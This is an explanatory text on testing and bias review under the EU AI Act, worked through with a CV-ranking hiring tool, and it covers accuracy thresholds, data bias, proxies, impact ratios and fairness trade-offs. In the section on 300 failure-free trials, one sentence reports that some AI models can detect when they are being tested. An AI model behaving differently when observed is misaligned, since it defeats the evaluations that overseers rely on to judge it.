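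The choice of test data can also affect the result. The data should represent the people on whom deployers will use the system, but matching several characteristics at once is difficult. A test set may contain the right share of women and the right share of older people and still include hardly any older women. Records of the same person may also end up in both the training data and the test data, which makes the test a less reliable measure of how the system will perform on new people. This can happen when a data set has several photographs of one patient, or when a hiring tool's data include someone who applied to five employers.

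Even a good test set is only a sample, so the rate it produces is an estimate. In the worked example, 126 of 600 applicants (21%) went unnoticed. The true rate probably lies between about 18% and 24%, which is below the company's threshold of 25%. If the company had tested only 60 such applicants and found the same rate, the range would have been about 11% to 31%, and it could not have known whether it had met the threshold.

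Comparing the system with people seems a natural way to set the threshold, but the provider must decide whether to use an average professional or the best. The threshold also depends on the system's role. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues suggest that software which replaces a dermatologist's check-up should do better than dermatologists, whereas a lower level may be enough if it only supports a family doctor. Tool A misses 20 of the 50 applicants whom recruiters would invite, which is a poor result if it decides whose CV a recruiter reads. If recruiters read every CV first and then run the tool on the ones they rejected, it can only give rejected applicants a second chance.

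The researchers doubt that harmonised standards will settle these matters. They expect the standard on accuracy to prescribe a procedure and leave the choices to the provider. That seems likely, since no single accuracy figure could suit both cancer detection and hiring. The provider's written reasons for each choice then matter more, because an authority that sees only the final score cannot tell whether the provider picked the metric before or after seeing the result.

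### What a test can measure and what needs a review

Buscemi and colleagues broke the Act's requirements down into 66 ways of checking a system. They labelled only 13 as tests of the system's behaviour, as opposed to controls on the organisation. The proportion varies widely by subject. For robustness, five of seven are tests, including stress tests, simulated attacks, and checks on whether a model's stated confidence matches its performance. For risk management, eight of nine are controls, and the only test checks for anomalies and new hazards once the system is in use.

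In the worked example, the company can measure how many applicants the tool misses. A reviewer can only judge whether the company's list of risks is complete and whether 21% is acceptable, and a second reviewer may reach a different conclusion from the same file.

Some checks are labelled as controls even though they cover things a company could measure. All seven checks on human oversight are controls, including the check that an operator can take over from the system at any time. But a company could also test oversight by putting some obviously wrong rankings into a recruiter's list and counting how often the recruiter corrects them. The company would learn far more from this than from confirming that the software has an override button.

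Working with the Swedish manufacturer Scania, the researchers tried their list on a system that detects cyberattacks inside vehicles. The team had tested the system under heavy simulated traffic and with artificial attacks. However, several entries describe what engineers should do rather than what they did, and the paper gives no test scores for the system. The trial shows that a team can apply the list to a real product, but not whether the list helps find faults the team would otherwise have missed.

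### What 300 trials without a failure can show

A test can miss rare failures. Even if the tool reads the employment dates correctly on all 300 CVs the company tests, it may still misread dates on others.

If the tool fails at a rate *p* and the trials are independent, the probability of *n* trials without a failure is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. To find the highest failure rate that would still produce no failures 5% of the time, statisticians solve (1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05. For large *n*, the answer is close to 3/*n*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. Statisticians call this the rule of three. After 300 trials without a failure, the company can rule out only failure rates above about 3/300, or 1%, at 95% confidence. A tool that processes 200,000 applications a year could pass this test and still misread 2,000 of them.

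The limit is much weaker for small groups. If only 30 of the 300 CVs came from people who use assistive software, the failure rate for them could be as high as about 10%. To rule out a rate above one in 10,000, the company would need 30,000 trials without a failure.

The calculation also assumes that the trials are independent, so 30 CVs in ten slightly different versions each do not count as 300 trials. The result holds only for conditions like those in the test. A test on 300 German CVs is weak evidence of how the tool will handle Portuguese ones. If applicants start to write their CVs with a new chatbot, the old result may no longer apply, which is one reason the provider has to keep monitoring the tool after sale. Some current AI models can also detect when they are being tested, which makes their behaviour in a test weaker evidence of their behaviour in use.

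Article 9 lets providers test in real-world conditions, subject to Article 60. For the CV-ranking tool, this could mean a trial at a few employers, with applicants who have agreed to take part. Their applications would be more like the ones the tool will later rank than anything in the company's archive, although people who agree to a trial may differ from those who refuse.

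## Bias review: what the law asks for and how it is carried out

A provider has to find out whom its system's failures affect, as well as how often they occur. Article 10 of the AI Act requires it to examine its data for bias and to act on what it finds. The Act does not define bias. *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies* (Ceccon, Cornacchia and colleagues, 2025) uses a definition from the standards organisation ISO, which describes data bias as a property of the data that, if unaddressed, makes an AI system work better or worse for different groups.

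### The duties in Article 10

The amended text, which appears in the European Commission's *Article 10*, contains four duties that matter for bias:

- The provider examines its data for biases that are likely to affect health and safety, harm fundamental rights or lead to discrimination prohibited by EU law (paragraph 2(f)).
- It takes appropriate measures to detect, prevent and mitigate those biases (paragraph 2(g)).
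- It identifies gaps in the data that prevent compliance, and ways to address them (paragraph 2(h)).
- It uses data that are relevant, sufficiently representative of the people concerned, and suited to the place and setting in which deployers will use the system (paragraphs 3 and 4).

A CV-ranking tool trained on applications to German and Dutch employers would probably not meet the last duty if its provider sold it in Portugal. Under Recital 67, quoted by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, the labels should also be relevant and representative. Labels are the answers a model learns from, such as "invited" or "not invited".

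The provider chooses the metrics for discriminatory impacts in its technical documentation, because neither Article 10 nor Annex IV prescribes a metric or sets a limit. If the tool shortlists 30% of men and 24% of women, the provider must report and examine the gap, but the Act does not specify whether a difference of six percentage points is too large. The European standard on bias, which might supply a method, has not yet been published.

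Under paragraph 6, the data rules apply only to the test data if the provider trains no model. This could cover a company that sends CVs to another firm's language model and asks for a score. *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* (Punzi, Tramacere and colleagues, 2026) presents a checklist for such tools, written with staff of the Italian bank Intesa Sanpaolo. The checklist has 94 items and 488 questions, and its items on data sources and design choices concern test data. Reviewers would then detect prejudice in the language model's own training data only through its effect on the scores.

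### Choosing the groups

The review starts with choosing which groups to compare. EU employment law prohibits discrimination on grounds of sex, racial or ethnic origin, religion or belief, disability, age and sexual orientation, so these are the obvious traits to compare by. The company behind the CV-ranking tool should also look at combinations, such as older women, and at traits that often go together with a protected one, such as a foreign degree.

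It helps to ask people outside the team, and the list of checks by Buscemi and colleagues includes whether affected users and communities take part in design and testing. But outsiders have blind spots too. In *A Crowd-Audited Atlas of Implicit Bias in LLM-Powered Agents* (Alexander, Li and colleagues, 2026), 500 American adults compared pairs of cases in which a language model had made different choices when it played members of different groups, and picked the case that more urgently needed a review. In one case, female characters were more likely than male ones to set off a siren when they met a stranger. One participant objected that this made women look overly fearful, while another found it realistic. A reviewer who expects women to be less suited to a job might likewise accept a gap in the rankings as realistic.

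### Old decisions in the labels

Next, the company traces where its labels came from. Suppose recruiters used to turn down qualified applicants with Turkish names. Those applicants' CVs are labelled "not invited", and the tool learns to rate similar CVs as weak. Adding more applications from the same period would not help, because their labels would reflect the same prejudice.

Ceccon and colleagues tested how much harm such labels do. They took seven well-known datasets, damaged the training data on purpose and then measured the results on test data that they had left alone. In one dataset, models predict whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year. The researchers compared the share of high earners that a model recognised among men and among women:

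| Change to the training data | Gap between men and women |
|---|---|
| None | 8 percentage points |
| All women removed | 21 points |
| 20% of high-earning women labelled as low earners | 21 points |
| 80% of high-earning women labelled as low earners | 52 points |

Mislabelling one high-earning woman in five did as much damage as leaving out every woman. Across eight comparisons, removing the disadvantaged group widened the gap significantly in only two, while mislabelling all its successful members did so in six. These experiments did not involve job applications, and real recruiters' prejudices are probably less uniform than labels changed by a researcher. Still, the results suggest that Ceccon and colleagues are right that underrepresentation is overemphasised. A company can use representative data, as the law requires, and still train its tool on unfair decisions.

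The researchers found that, with 20% of the labels wrong, leaving the disadvantaged group out of the training data gave a smaller gap in six of the eight comparisons. Most of these differences were too small to distinguish from the variation between runs. Excluding the group would be a poor remedy for a hiring tool in any case, because the training data would no longer represent the applicants.

The researchers had undamaged test data, but the company's own test counts the recruiters' unfair rejections as correct, as with career breaks. To get around this, the company can take a sample of rejected CVs, remove the names and have several people judge them again. Punzi and colleagues would have the company record how it chose these people, whether they work for it, and whether they bring different perspectives. If the new judges would have invited a much larger share of the rejected Turkish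 applicants than of the other rejected applicants, the company has good reason to distrust the old labels.

### Stand-ins for protected traits

Deleting a protected trait from the data rarely prevents discrimination, although many developers hope it will. Other details, which researchers call proxies, still reveal the trait. A first name or membership of a women's football club can indicate sex, and a long gap in employment can do so less reliably.

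Ceccon and colleagues measure how strong the proxies in a dataset are by training a second model to predict the protected trait from all the other variables. They score the model by how often it ranks a random member of one group above a random member of the other, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The model scored 0.93 for sex in the income data, but only 0.68 for ethnicity in an employment dataset.

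Strong proxies made bad labels more harmful. In the two datasets with the weakest proxies, even the most extreme mislabelling did not widen the gap significantly. Removing the strongest proxies from the income data one by one reduced the damage from wrong labels, probably because a model can reproduce a prejudice against a group only if its inputs indicate who belongs to that group.

But a proxy can also be relevant to the job. Fluent Turkish is evidence of a person's origin, and it is also a real qualification for a post in a Turkish-speaking neighbourhood. The company can find out what a detail contributes by running an ablation test, removing the detail from every CV and comparing the results. As with the career breaks, someone still has to decide whether a fairer result is worth a loss of accuracy.

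### Testing the output, correcting and retesting

Suppose the company now examines version 3.2 for bias by ethnic origin. It takes 1,000 CVs from people with German names and makes a copy of each in which it changes only certain details. The figures are invented:

| What differs in the copy | State of the tool | Originals shortlisted | Copies shortlisted |
|---|---|---|---|
| A Turkish name | Version 3.2 | 300 | 261 |
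| A Turkish name | Names hidden from the tool | 298 | 298 |
| Name, Turkish among the languages, voluntary work for a Turkish association | Names hidden | 298 | 274 |
| The same three details | Names and voluntary work hidden | 296 | 289 |

The second test was bound to give a perfect result, because the only detail that differs is now hidden from the tool. A careless company would stop there, but the wider test shows that the tool still reacts to other signs of Turkish origin. After the second correction, a gap of seven remains, apparently because of the entry on languages. The company has to find out why an additional language lowers anyone's ranking.

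The company must also repeat its tests for the other groups, because a correction that helps one group can hurt another. Hiding voluntary work, for example, may disadvantage young applicants with little other experience. The final record should cover the corrections the company tried and rejected as well as the ones it kept.

If the tool relies on another firm's closed language model, the company can do these tests but not much more. With an open model, it could also analyse which features drive the scores. Punzi and colleagues point out that the maker of a general-purpose model has to give its customers only high-level information about the model, its development and its data. More detailed documentation, including the reasons for key design choices, goes to the AI Office and national authorities. The EU's voluntary code of practice largely fails to close this gap, so the company may have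 to obtain the missing information through its written agreement with the supplier.

### Measuring ethnic bias without data on ethnicity

Paired CVs show how a tool reacts to the details the testers chose to change. To find out how real applicants fare, the company needs to know each applicant's group, and few CVs state a person's ethnic origin. The test for proxies also depends on this information, because the second model has to be trained on applicants whose group is known.

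EU data protection law normally forbids processing special category data, which include ethnic origin, religion, health and sexual orientation. Sex and age are not on the list, so a company can compare men with women under the ordinary rules. This makes it much easier to check for sexism or ageism than for racism or discrimination against disabled people.

According to *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026), legal scholars have mainly turned to data protection law to make up for weak enforcement of discrimination law in cases of algorithmic bias. Data protection law also makes some of that bias hard to measure.

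### What Article 4a permits

The AI Act has contained an exception for this purpose from the start, originally in Article 10(5). The 2026 amendment replaced that paragraph with Article 4a, which lets providers of high-risk systems process special category data to the extent "strictly necessary" for detecting and correcting bias. The text published by the Future of Life Institute sets six conditions on top of ordinary data protection law:

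1. Other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not do the job effectively.
2. The provider limits re-use of the data by technical means and applies state-of-the-art security, including pseudonymisation.
3. Only authorised people have access, and the provider controls and documents that access.
4. No other party receives the data or gets access to them.
5. The provider deletes the data once it has corrected the bias or the retention period has ended, whichever comes first.
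6. Its records explain why the processing was strictly necessary and why other data would not have been enough.

Read literally, the fourth condition would stop the company from giving applicants' ethnic data to an independent auditor, which could hinder an outside review. It would also stop an employer that had collected such data for its own bias check from passing them to the company. The employer might have to run the test itself and share only the totals.

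The duty to delete protects applicants, but it makes the review's result harder to verify. An authority that questions the review two years later may find a signed report but no data for repeating the test. The company will have the same problem when it wants to compare a new version of the tool with the old one.

Article 4a also allows deployers of high-risk systems, and providers and deployers of other AI systems and models, to process special category data for the same purpose and under the same conditions. The old paragraph did not cover them. In the recitals, the European Parliament and Council give the example of tools that score applications for public permits or licences, where bias could keep certain groups from using public services. An employer could also use the exception to check how the CV-ranking tool treats its own applicants. However, the article expressly creates no duty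 for any of these organisations to look for bias, so an employer can choose not to use the exception.

The Commission's draft was looser, requiring only that the processing be "necessary". The European Data Protection Board (EDPB) and the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS) objected to this in *EDPB-EDPS Joint Opinion 1/2026* (2026). The legislators restored strict necessity throughout. The two bodies also wanted to limit processing outside the high-risk class to cases where the possible harm is serious enough. The final text limits it to biases that are likely to affect health, safety or fundamental rights or to lead to prohibited discrimination, but has no separate test of seriousness.

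Article 4a already applies, so that providers can prepare before the high-risk duties begin. It does not replace the rest of data protection law, and the two bodies stress that data protection authorities are the main supervisors of this processing. A company could therefore satisfy the authority that checks its tool and still face action from a data protection authority. IAPP's *A view from Brussels*, a 2026 column from the association of privacy professionals, reported that joint guidelines by the Commission and the EDPB would cover bias detection and might be final by the end of the year.

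### Volunteered, inferred and synthetic data

The company may have no ethnic data even if it is permitted to process them. It has three main ways to get the data or do without them, and each can distort the result.

The company can ask applicants to state their ethnic origin voluntarily, but those who fear discrimination may be the least willing to answer. Suppose the tool shortlists 25% of majority applicants and 180 of 1,000 minority applicants, or 18%. If only 300 of the minority applicants answer and the tool shortlists 69 of them, the company will calculate a minority rate of 23% and see a gap of two percentage points instead of seven. Applicants may also doubt that answering is voluntary when the question comes from somebody who decides whether to hire them.

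Another option is to guess people's origin from their names or addresses. Wrong guesses mix the groups and usually make the gap look smaller. If the tool shortlists 30% of the majority and 20% of the minority, but three in ten people guessed to be in the minority actually belong to the majority, the minority's rate appears to be 23%. Guessing can also make the gap look larger. If the tool reacts to names, it will treat minority applicants with recognisable names worst, and the guess will pick out those applicants and miss the others. Guessing does not avoid data protection law either, because a guess about somebody's ethnic origin is probably special category data too.

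Article 4a requires the company to consider synthetic data first. The paired CVs above are partly synthetic, and their advantage is that each pair differs only in the chosen details. But they contain only the differences their author thought of. Real applicants with Turkish roots may differ from others in their schools, career paths or CV layout, and any of these could affect the ranking.

If the company asks a language model to write the CVs, they may contain stereotypes. Alexander and colleagues had a model play people of different backgrounds in everyday situations. In 20 scenarios that offered a formal and an informal way of getting in touch, its Native American and Pacific Islander characters chose the formal one 40% of the time, compared with 57% for White, Black and Asian characters. The researchers had searched for scenarios with such differences, so these figures don't measure how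 common the differences are. But the results show that a model can invent group differences nobody asked for, and a hiring tool tested on such applicants might pass or fail because of them.

A sensible company would combine these methods and state the weakness of each. If paired CVs and volunteered data both show a gap, it is probably real. If neither does, a gap may still exist, because a low response rate and a narrow set of CVs can both hide it.

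### Why a tool can pass the review and still discriminate

*Discrimination, artificial intelligence, and algorithmic decision-making* (Zuiderveen Borgesius, 2018), a study for the Council of Europe, treats discrimination law and data protection law as separate safeguards. The AI Act adds a third set of rules, and complying with one set does not establish compliance with the others.

A bias review mostly compares groups, but discrimination law also protects individuals. Treating even one person less favourably because of a protected trait is direct discrimination. If a hiring tool marks down women who apply for technical jobs and men who apply for care jobs, the two effects could cancel out in the overall figures, but each rejected applicant may still have a claim. A disabled applicant may also be entitled to reasonable accommodation, such as a different application format, even if the tool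 treats disabled people well on average.

Indirect discrimination occurs when an apparently neutral criterion puts a protected group at a particular disadvantage, unless the criterion serves a legitimate aim by appropriate and necessary means. A gap in results between groups can therefore be lawful. An employer can probably justify requiring excellent German in a call centre, even if this excludes many immigrants, but will find it harder to justify the same requirement for a warehouse job. Because the justification depends on the job, the provider of the CV-ranking tool cannot decide in advance whether a criterion is justified for every customer. But it can tell employers which criteria produce a gap, so they know what they may have to justify.

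Some corrections may themselves be unlawful. The company could close a gap by adding five points to the score of every applicant from a disadvantaged group, but that would treat individuals differently because of their ethnic origin, which the law allows only within narrow limits. Article 4a permits using ethnic data to find and correct bias, but it does not make every correction lawful. Improving the labels or removing an irrelevant criterion is usually safer.

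A rejected applicant who suspects discrimination can turn to an equality body, a public institution that helps victims and can request the tool's technical documentation. *How to use the Artificial Intelligence Act to investigate AI bias* (2025), a guide from Equinet, the European network of these bodies, covers how to understand bias in the documentation's performance measures and data requirements. For the CV-ranking tool, an investigator could start with the groups the company left out, then ask whose decisions the tool learned from.

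## Bias measures and what their results can show

For each group, a bias review gives the company behind the CV-ranking tool the number of people who applied, the number the tool shortlisted and, if somebody has judged the applicants separately, the number who were suitable for the job. The company can use these counts to calculate several measures of bias. A tool can do well on one measure and badly on another, and some results are based on too few people to mean much.

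### The main measures

The selection rate is the share of a group's members who receive the favourable outcome, in this case a place on the shortlist. The impact ratio is a group's selection rate divided by the selection rate of the group selected most often. To calculate either, the company needs to know only who applied, who got through and who belongs to which group. For the other common measures, it also has to know who was suitable:

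| Measure | Calculation for each group |
|---|---|
| Selection rate | Shortlisted applicants ÷ all applicants |
| Impact ratio | The group's selection rate ÷ the highest group's selection rate |
| False positive rate (FPR) | Unsuitable applicants on the shortlist ÷ all unsuitable applicants |
| False negative rate (FNR) | Suitable applicants the tool missed ÷ all suitable applicants |
| Positive predictive value (PPV) | Suitable applicants on the shortlist ÷ all shortlisted applicants |

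Positive predictive value (PPV) is another name for precision, and the false negative rate (FNR) is 100% minus recall. *Fair prediction with disparate impact* (Chouldechova, 2017) uses "error rate balance" to mean that the false positive rate and the FNR are each the same in every group, and "predictive parity" to mean that PPV is the same in every group.

A gap in false negative rates hurts applicants most directly, because the tool overlooks good candidates from one group more often. A gap in PPV can do harm later. If a smaller share of the shortlisted candidates from one group turns out to be suitable, recruiters may start to distrust everyone the tool recommends from that group.

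### The four-fifths rule

The usual threshold for the impact ratio is 0.80, which comes from guidelines that US federal agencies issued in 1978 on hiring tests and other selection procedures. Under the text published by the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC, 2024), the agencies generally regard a group's selection rate as evidence of adverse impact if it is below four-fifths of the highest group's rate, but not if it is above.

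The same paragraph contains exceptions and provisions for small samples that people leave out when they reduce the rule to a pass mark of 0.80. A smaller gap can still count if it is statistically and practically significant, and a larger one may not count if it rests on small numbers and is not statistically significant. When the numbers are too small to be reliable, the agencies may look at a longer period, or at how the same procedure worked in similar circumstances elsewhere.

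The rule covers race, sex and ethnic group, but not age or disability. It applies first to the hiring process as a whole. If the overall result shows no adverse impact, the agencies usually do not expect the employer to examine each stage. Interviews that favour women could therefore offset a CV-ranking tool that marks women down, although they would not help the women the tool rejected.

The rule's future in the United States is uncertain. In June 2026 the Justice Department issued an opinion that the EEOC's guidelines are unconstitutional because they pressure employers to discriminate by race. The opinion does not change the underlying civil rights law or end claims by private parties or under state law, according to National Law Review's *DOJ Concludes EEOC Disparate-Impact Guidelines Violate the Constitution* (2026). The EEOC also plans to rescind its part of the guidelines. The National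 Law Review reported a projected date of November 2026 for the final rule, but the EEOC had apparently not issued it by early December.

The 0.80 threshold will probably stay in use longer than the guidelines, because researchers and auditors have adopted it for their own work. *Counterfactual Bias Testing for Application Tracking System* (2026) uses it to judge who stays on a shortlist when details in the CVs change. The paper also extends the threshold "by analogy" to two measures of ranking quality, for which it has no legal basis.

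### A worked example with three groups

Suppose the CV-ranking tool produces these results:

| Group | Applicants | Shortlisted | Selection rate | Impact ratio | 95% interval | Four-fifths rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1,000 | 300 | 30% | 1.00 | – | Reference group |
| B | 800 | 200 | 25% | 0.83 | 0.72 to 0.97 | Pass |
| C | 30 | 6 | 20% | 0.67 | 0.32 to 1.37 | Fail |

The ratios come from a sample, so they are estimates of what the tool would produce in the long run with similar applicants. If the company repeated the exercise many times with new applicants and calculated an interval each time, about 95% of the intervals would contain the long-run ratio.

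The calculation uses logarithms because a ratio can't fall below zero but can rise far above one, which makes its uncertainty lopsided. For group B it goes as follows:

1. Take the natural logarithm of the ratio: ln(0.833) = −0.182.
2. Calculate the standard error, which measures how much this logarithm would vary from sample to sample: √(1/200 − 1/800 + 1/300 − 1/1,000) = 0.078.
3. Go 1.96 standard errors in each direction: −0.182 ± 0.153, or −0.335 to −0.029.
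4. Reverse the logarithm: e^(−0.335) = 0.72 and e^(−0.029) = 0.97.

For group C, the logarithm is −0.405 and the standard error is √(1/6 − 1/30 + 1/300 − 1/1,000) = 0.368. The range is −0.405 ± 0.722, which gives a ratio between 0.32 and 1.37. Most of the uncertainty comes from the term 1/6, because the tool shortlisted only six people from this group.

*Statistical Approaches for Assessing Disparate Impact in Fair Housing Cases* (2023), a review of methods for such ratios, recommends calculating the interval from the logarithm of the ratio for samples of up to about 50, but favors using the ratio itself for larger samples. Using the ratio itself would make little difference for group B.

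Group B passes the four-fifths rule, but its interval excludes 1, so the tool almost certainly selects people from group B less often than people from group A. If both groups had the same chance of selection, a gap this large would appear in only about 2% of samples. Group C fails the rule, but the data do not show whether the tool treats it differently from group A, because its interval includes 1. Shortlisting two more people from group C would have raised its ratio to 0.89.

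Such false alarms are common in small groups. If the tool gave every applicant the same 30% chance, a group of 30 would still fall below four-fifths of that rate in about 28% of samples. The housing review cites a 1979 analysis in which Greenberg found that strict use of the rule causes false alarms more often than the conventional 5% of the time, without greatly reducing the number of real gaps it misses.

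But the result does not rule out bias against group C, because the true ratio could be as low as 0.32. With so few applicants, the interval would have excluded equality only if the tool had shortlisted three or fewer of them. With about 100 applicants from group C and the same 20% selection rate, the data would have been enough to establish a difference.

*Access Denied* (2025) examined how sample size affects audits in two datasets. Cutting the sample by 70% reduced the share of results within the full audit's 95% interval from 100% to 68%. Audits with fewer than 1,000 records were unreliable, and some found bias against the wrong group when the real disparity was small.

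### What the ratio leaves out

The impact ratio for the same set of decisions depends on whether the company counts successes or failures. The tool rejects 75% of group B and 70% of group A, so the ratio of the rejection rates is only 1.07. US housing cases usually compare rejection rates, with 1.25 as the rule of thumb. Group B is therefore close to the limit when the company compares success rates, but far from it when the company compares rejection rates.

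The ratio also does not show how many people a gap affects. A tool that shortlists 2% of one group and 1% of another has an impact ratio of 0.50, but the gap is only one percentage point. With rates of 90% and 75%, the ratio is 0.83 and the tool passes, even though 15 more people in every hundred are not shortlisted in the second group. According to the housing review, the 2020 US guidelines for federal contractors therefore use the difference in percentage points as well as the ratio. Readers can calculate both if a company reports the counts.

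### Who has to prove what

Group B's interval excludes 1 but includes 0.80. The data therefore show that the tool selects group B less often, but not that the long-run ratio is above four-fifths.

Whether group B passes then depends on the burden of proof. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (Cen and Alur, 2024) suggests treating an audit as a hypothesis test, in which the starting assumption is a legal presumption and the party that disputes it must produce the evidence. If the law presumed that every ratio was at least 0.80, an authority could not refute this for group B or group C, but if the company had to prove it, the company would fail for both. At the same selection rates, the company would need about fourteen times as many applicants in groups A and B, or some 25,000 people, to succeed for group B.

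A sensible report would allow for an inconclusive verdict as well as pass and fail. *Fairness Auditing After Model Updating* (2026) includes such a verdict when assessing how a gap changes from one version of a model to another. It classifies the change as a reduction, an increase or too small to matter only if the whole interval supports that conclusion, and otherwise as inconclusive. On the same principle, the results for both groups in the worked example would be inconclusive against the 0.80 limit.

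Under this scheme, if the 95% intervals are valid, at most 5% of all audits reach a wrong conclusion, but the proportion can be higher among the audits that reach a conclusion. If only a fifth of audits were conclusive, up to a quarter of those could be wrong.

Verdicts close to a limit can also change for technical reasons. *Same Model, Different People* (2026) tested the same models under different numerical settings, such as the precision with which a computer stores numbers, and checked whether the gaps between groups stayed within five percentage points. Changing the settings changed six of the 17 pass-or-fail verdicts that sampling error had left unsettled, and none of the 43 settled ones. The researchers made this split after seeing the results, but it suggests that a company should test the tool on the settings its customers will use, particularly when the result is close.

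### Why the measures cannot all be equal

In most cases, the company cannot satisfy everyone by making all the measures equal across groups. Chouldechova proved this using only the definitions in the table of measures.

Take a group of *N* applicants, of whom a share *p* is truly suitable.

1. The group has *N* × *p* suitable applicants, and the tool finds all but the FNR. The number of suitable people on the shortlist is therefore *N* × *p* × (1 − FNR).
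2. PPV is the suitable share of the shortlist. For each suitable person on it, there are (1 − PPV)/PPV unsuitable ones. The number of unsuitable people on the shortlist is *N* × *p* × (1 − FNR) × (1 − PPV)/PPV.
3. The group has *N* × (1 − *p*) unsuitable applicants in total. Dividing the unsuitable people on the shortlist by this number gives the false positive rate, and *N* cancels out:

**FPR = *p*/(1 − *p*) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR)**

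If two groups have the same PPV and FNR, only *p*/(1 − *p*) can differ between them on the right side of the equation. So if the groups have different shares of suitable people, their false positive rates must differ, unless the tool never shortlists an unsuitable person, in which case both rates are zero.

Suppose groups D and E each have 1,000 applicants, of whom 50% in group D and 30% in group E are suitable. The tool has a PPV of 0.8 and an FNR of 0.2 in both groups. The false positive rate is 1 × 0.25 × 0.8 = 20% for group D (100 of 500 unsuitable applicants) and 0.43 × 0.25 × 0.8 = 8.6% for group E (60 of 700).

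The company could choose to equalise something else for group E, but each choice has a price:

| Result | Shortlisted | PPV | FNR | FPR | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group D, for comparison | 500 | 80% | 20% | 20% | 1.00 |
| Group E with equal PPV and FNR | 300 | 80% | 20% | 8.6% | 0.60 |
| Group E with equal error rates | 380 | 63% | 20% | 20% | 0.76 |
| Group E with equal selection rates | 500 | 54% | 10% | 33% | 1.00 |

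The last row assumes that the longer shortlist includes 270 of the 300 suitable people. It is the only version that passes the four-fifths rule, but almost half of the people it shortlists from group E are unsuitable.

A similar result holds for scores. *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* (2016), by Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, considers a tool that gives each person a probability of being suitable. The tool is calibrated if, for instance, 70% of the people in each group with a score of 0.7 are suitable. The three researchers asked whether a calibrated tool could also give suitable people the same average score in both groups, and do the same for unsuitable people.

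In both groups, unsuitable people have an average score of *x* and suitable people have an average score of *y*. Calibration means that a group's scores add up to its number of suitable members, so (1 − *p*)*x* + *py* = *p*, where *p* is the group's share of suitable people. For group D this becomes *x* + *y* = 1, and for group E it becomes 0.7*x* + 0.3*y* = 0.3. The only solution is *x* = 0 and *y* = 1, so the tool makes no mistakes. All three conditions can therefore hold only if the predictions are perfect or the groups have equal shares of suitable people.

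### The dispute over COMPAS

These results came out of an argument about COMPAS, a program that US courts use to estimate how likely a defendant is to reoffend. ProPublica found that black defendants who did not reoffend were nearly twice as likely as white ones to get a high-risk rating. Northpointe, the company that made COMPAS, replied that a high-risk rating was equally accurate for both groups.

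Chouldechova examined the records of 6,150 defendants from Broward County, Florida, and found that both sides had described the data correctly. Of these defendants, 51% of those who were black and 39% of those who were white had reoffended. Because these shares differed, the error rates could not be equal when the positive predictive value (PPV) was equal. A large imbalance remained at a stricter cut-off for "high risk" than the one ProPublica used, which some critics had considered too low.

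The mathematics does not determine which measure should take priority. Chouldechova calls fairness a social and ethical concept rather than a statistical one, and notes that a tool that meets a statistical criterion can still cause unequal harm, depending on how it is used. For the CV-ranking tool, applicants would probably give priority to equal false negative rates, while employers would probably favor equal PPV.

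The argument also has a weakness when applied to hiring, because it takes *p* as given and the company knows only whom recruiters considered suitable. Suppose recruiters failed to recognise 200 of 500 suitable people in group E. The tool that shortlists 300 people from this group then misses at least 200 of the 500, or 40%, although the company measured an FNR of 20%. In that case, the supposed difference between the groups is a product of discrimination, and the company can't use it to excuse a low impact ratio.

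### Older women and other combined groups

A tool can treat women and older people acceptably on average and still treat older women badly. Suppose it ranks 500 people in each of four groups:

| Group | Shortlisted | Selection rate |
|---|---|---|
| Younger men | 150 | 30% |
| Younger women | 160 | 32% |
| Older men | 160 | 32% |
| Older women | 110 | 22% |

The selection rate is 31% for men and 27% for women, an impact ratio of 0.87. Comparing younger with older applicants gives the same figures. A company that checks sex and age separately would pass its tool on both. But the ratio for older women, compared with either of the groups selected most often, is only 0.69 (interval 0.56 to 0.85).

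This gap is clear because each group has 500 members. With 50 in each group and the same rates, the interval would run from 0.36 to 1.33, so the company could not rule out chance. Groups shrink quickly as a review combines more traits. Two sexes, four age bands and five ethnic groups make 40 combinations, so 1,000 applicants would average 25 per combination.

Testing more groups also produces more false alarms. If a company runs independent tests on 20 groups at the usual 5% significance level, it has a 64% chance of finding at least one apparent violation even if the tool treats all the groups equally. The company can use a stricter level to correct for this, but it will then miss more real gaps.

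*Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness*, Antonio Ferrara's doctoral thesis, criticises fixed thresholds because they often flag noise in small combined groups and miss substantial gaps in large ones. Ferrara proposes a method that adapts to group size, using a standard significance test for large groups and Bayesian statistics for small ones. It also calculates the smallest disparity that the data could reveal for each group, which would be useful in any bias report. A company's finding of no bias against older women means little if its data included so few of them that it could only have detected a gap of 20 percentage points or more.

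A company can collect results over a longer period, as the US guidelines suggest, or combine data from several employers if data protection law allows it. Both approaches take time and can mix results from different versions of the tool or different kinds of job. For very small groups, reading the rejected CVs may be more informative than any ratio.

### Equal rates with unequal treatment

A hiring tool can select groups at equal rates and still have biases that cancel each other out. Ferrara's thesis describes a way to look for them, in which a second model predicts each applicant's group using only the explanations of the tool's decisions, meaning how much each detail in the CV raised or lowered the score. If the predictions are better than chance, the tool treats the groups differently even where the selection rates match.

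Unequal rates can also result from a legitimate job requirement. Another of Ferrara's methods removes the influence of job-related details and tests whether a link with the protected trait remains. The method doesn't require access to the tool's internals, but someone still has to decide which details are legitimately related to the job.

### The provider's choice of metric, data and model

An impact ratio depends on several choices the provider makes before calculating it, including the cut-off score for success. In *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions*, Gaebler, Goel and colleagues (2024) had GPT-3.5 rate 801 real applicants for teaching jobs in Texas on a scale from 1 to 5. When only a 5 counted as success, the model favoured Black and Hispanic applicants over White ones. When a 4 was enough, it favoured White applicants. When a 3 was enough, the groups were nearly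 equal. The estimates were imprecise, so some of these shifts may be due to chance, but a provider could have reported any of the three results from the same ratings.

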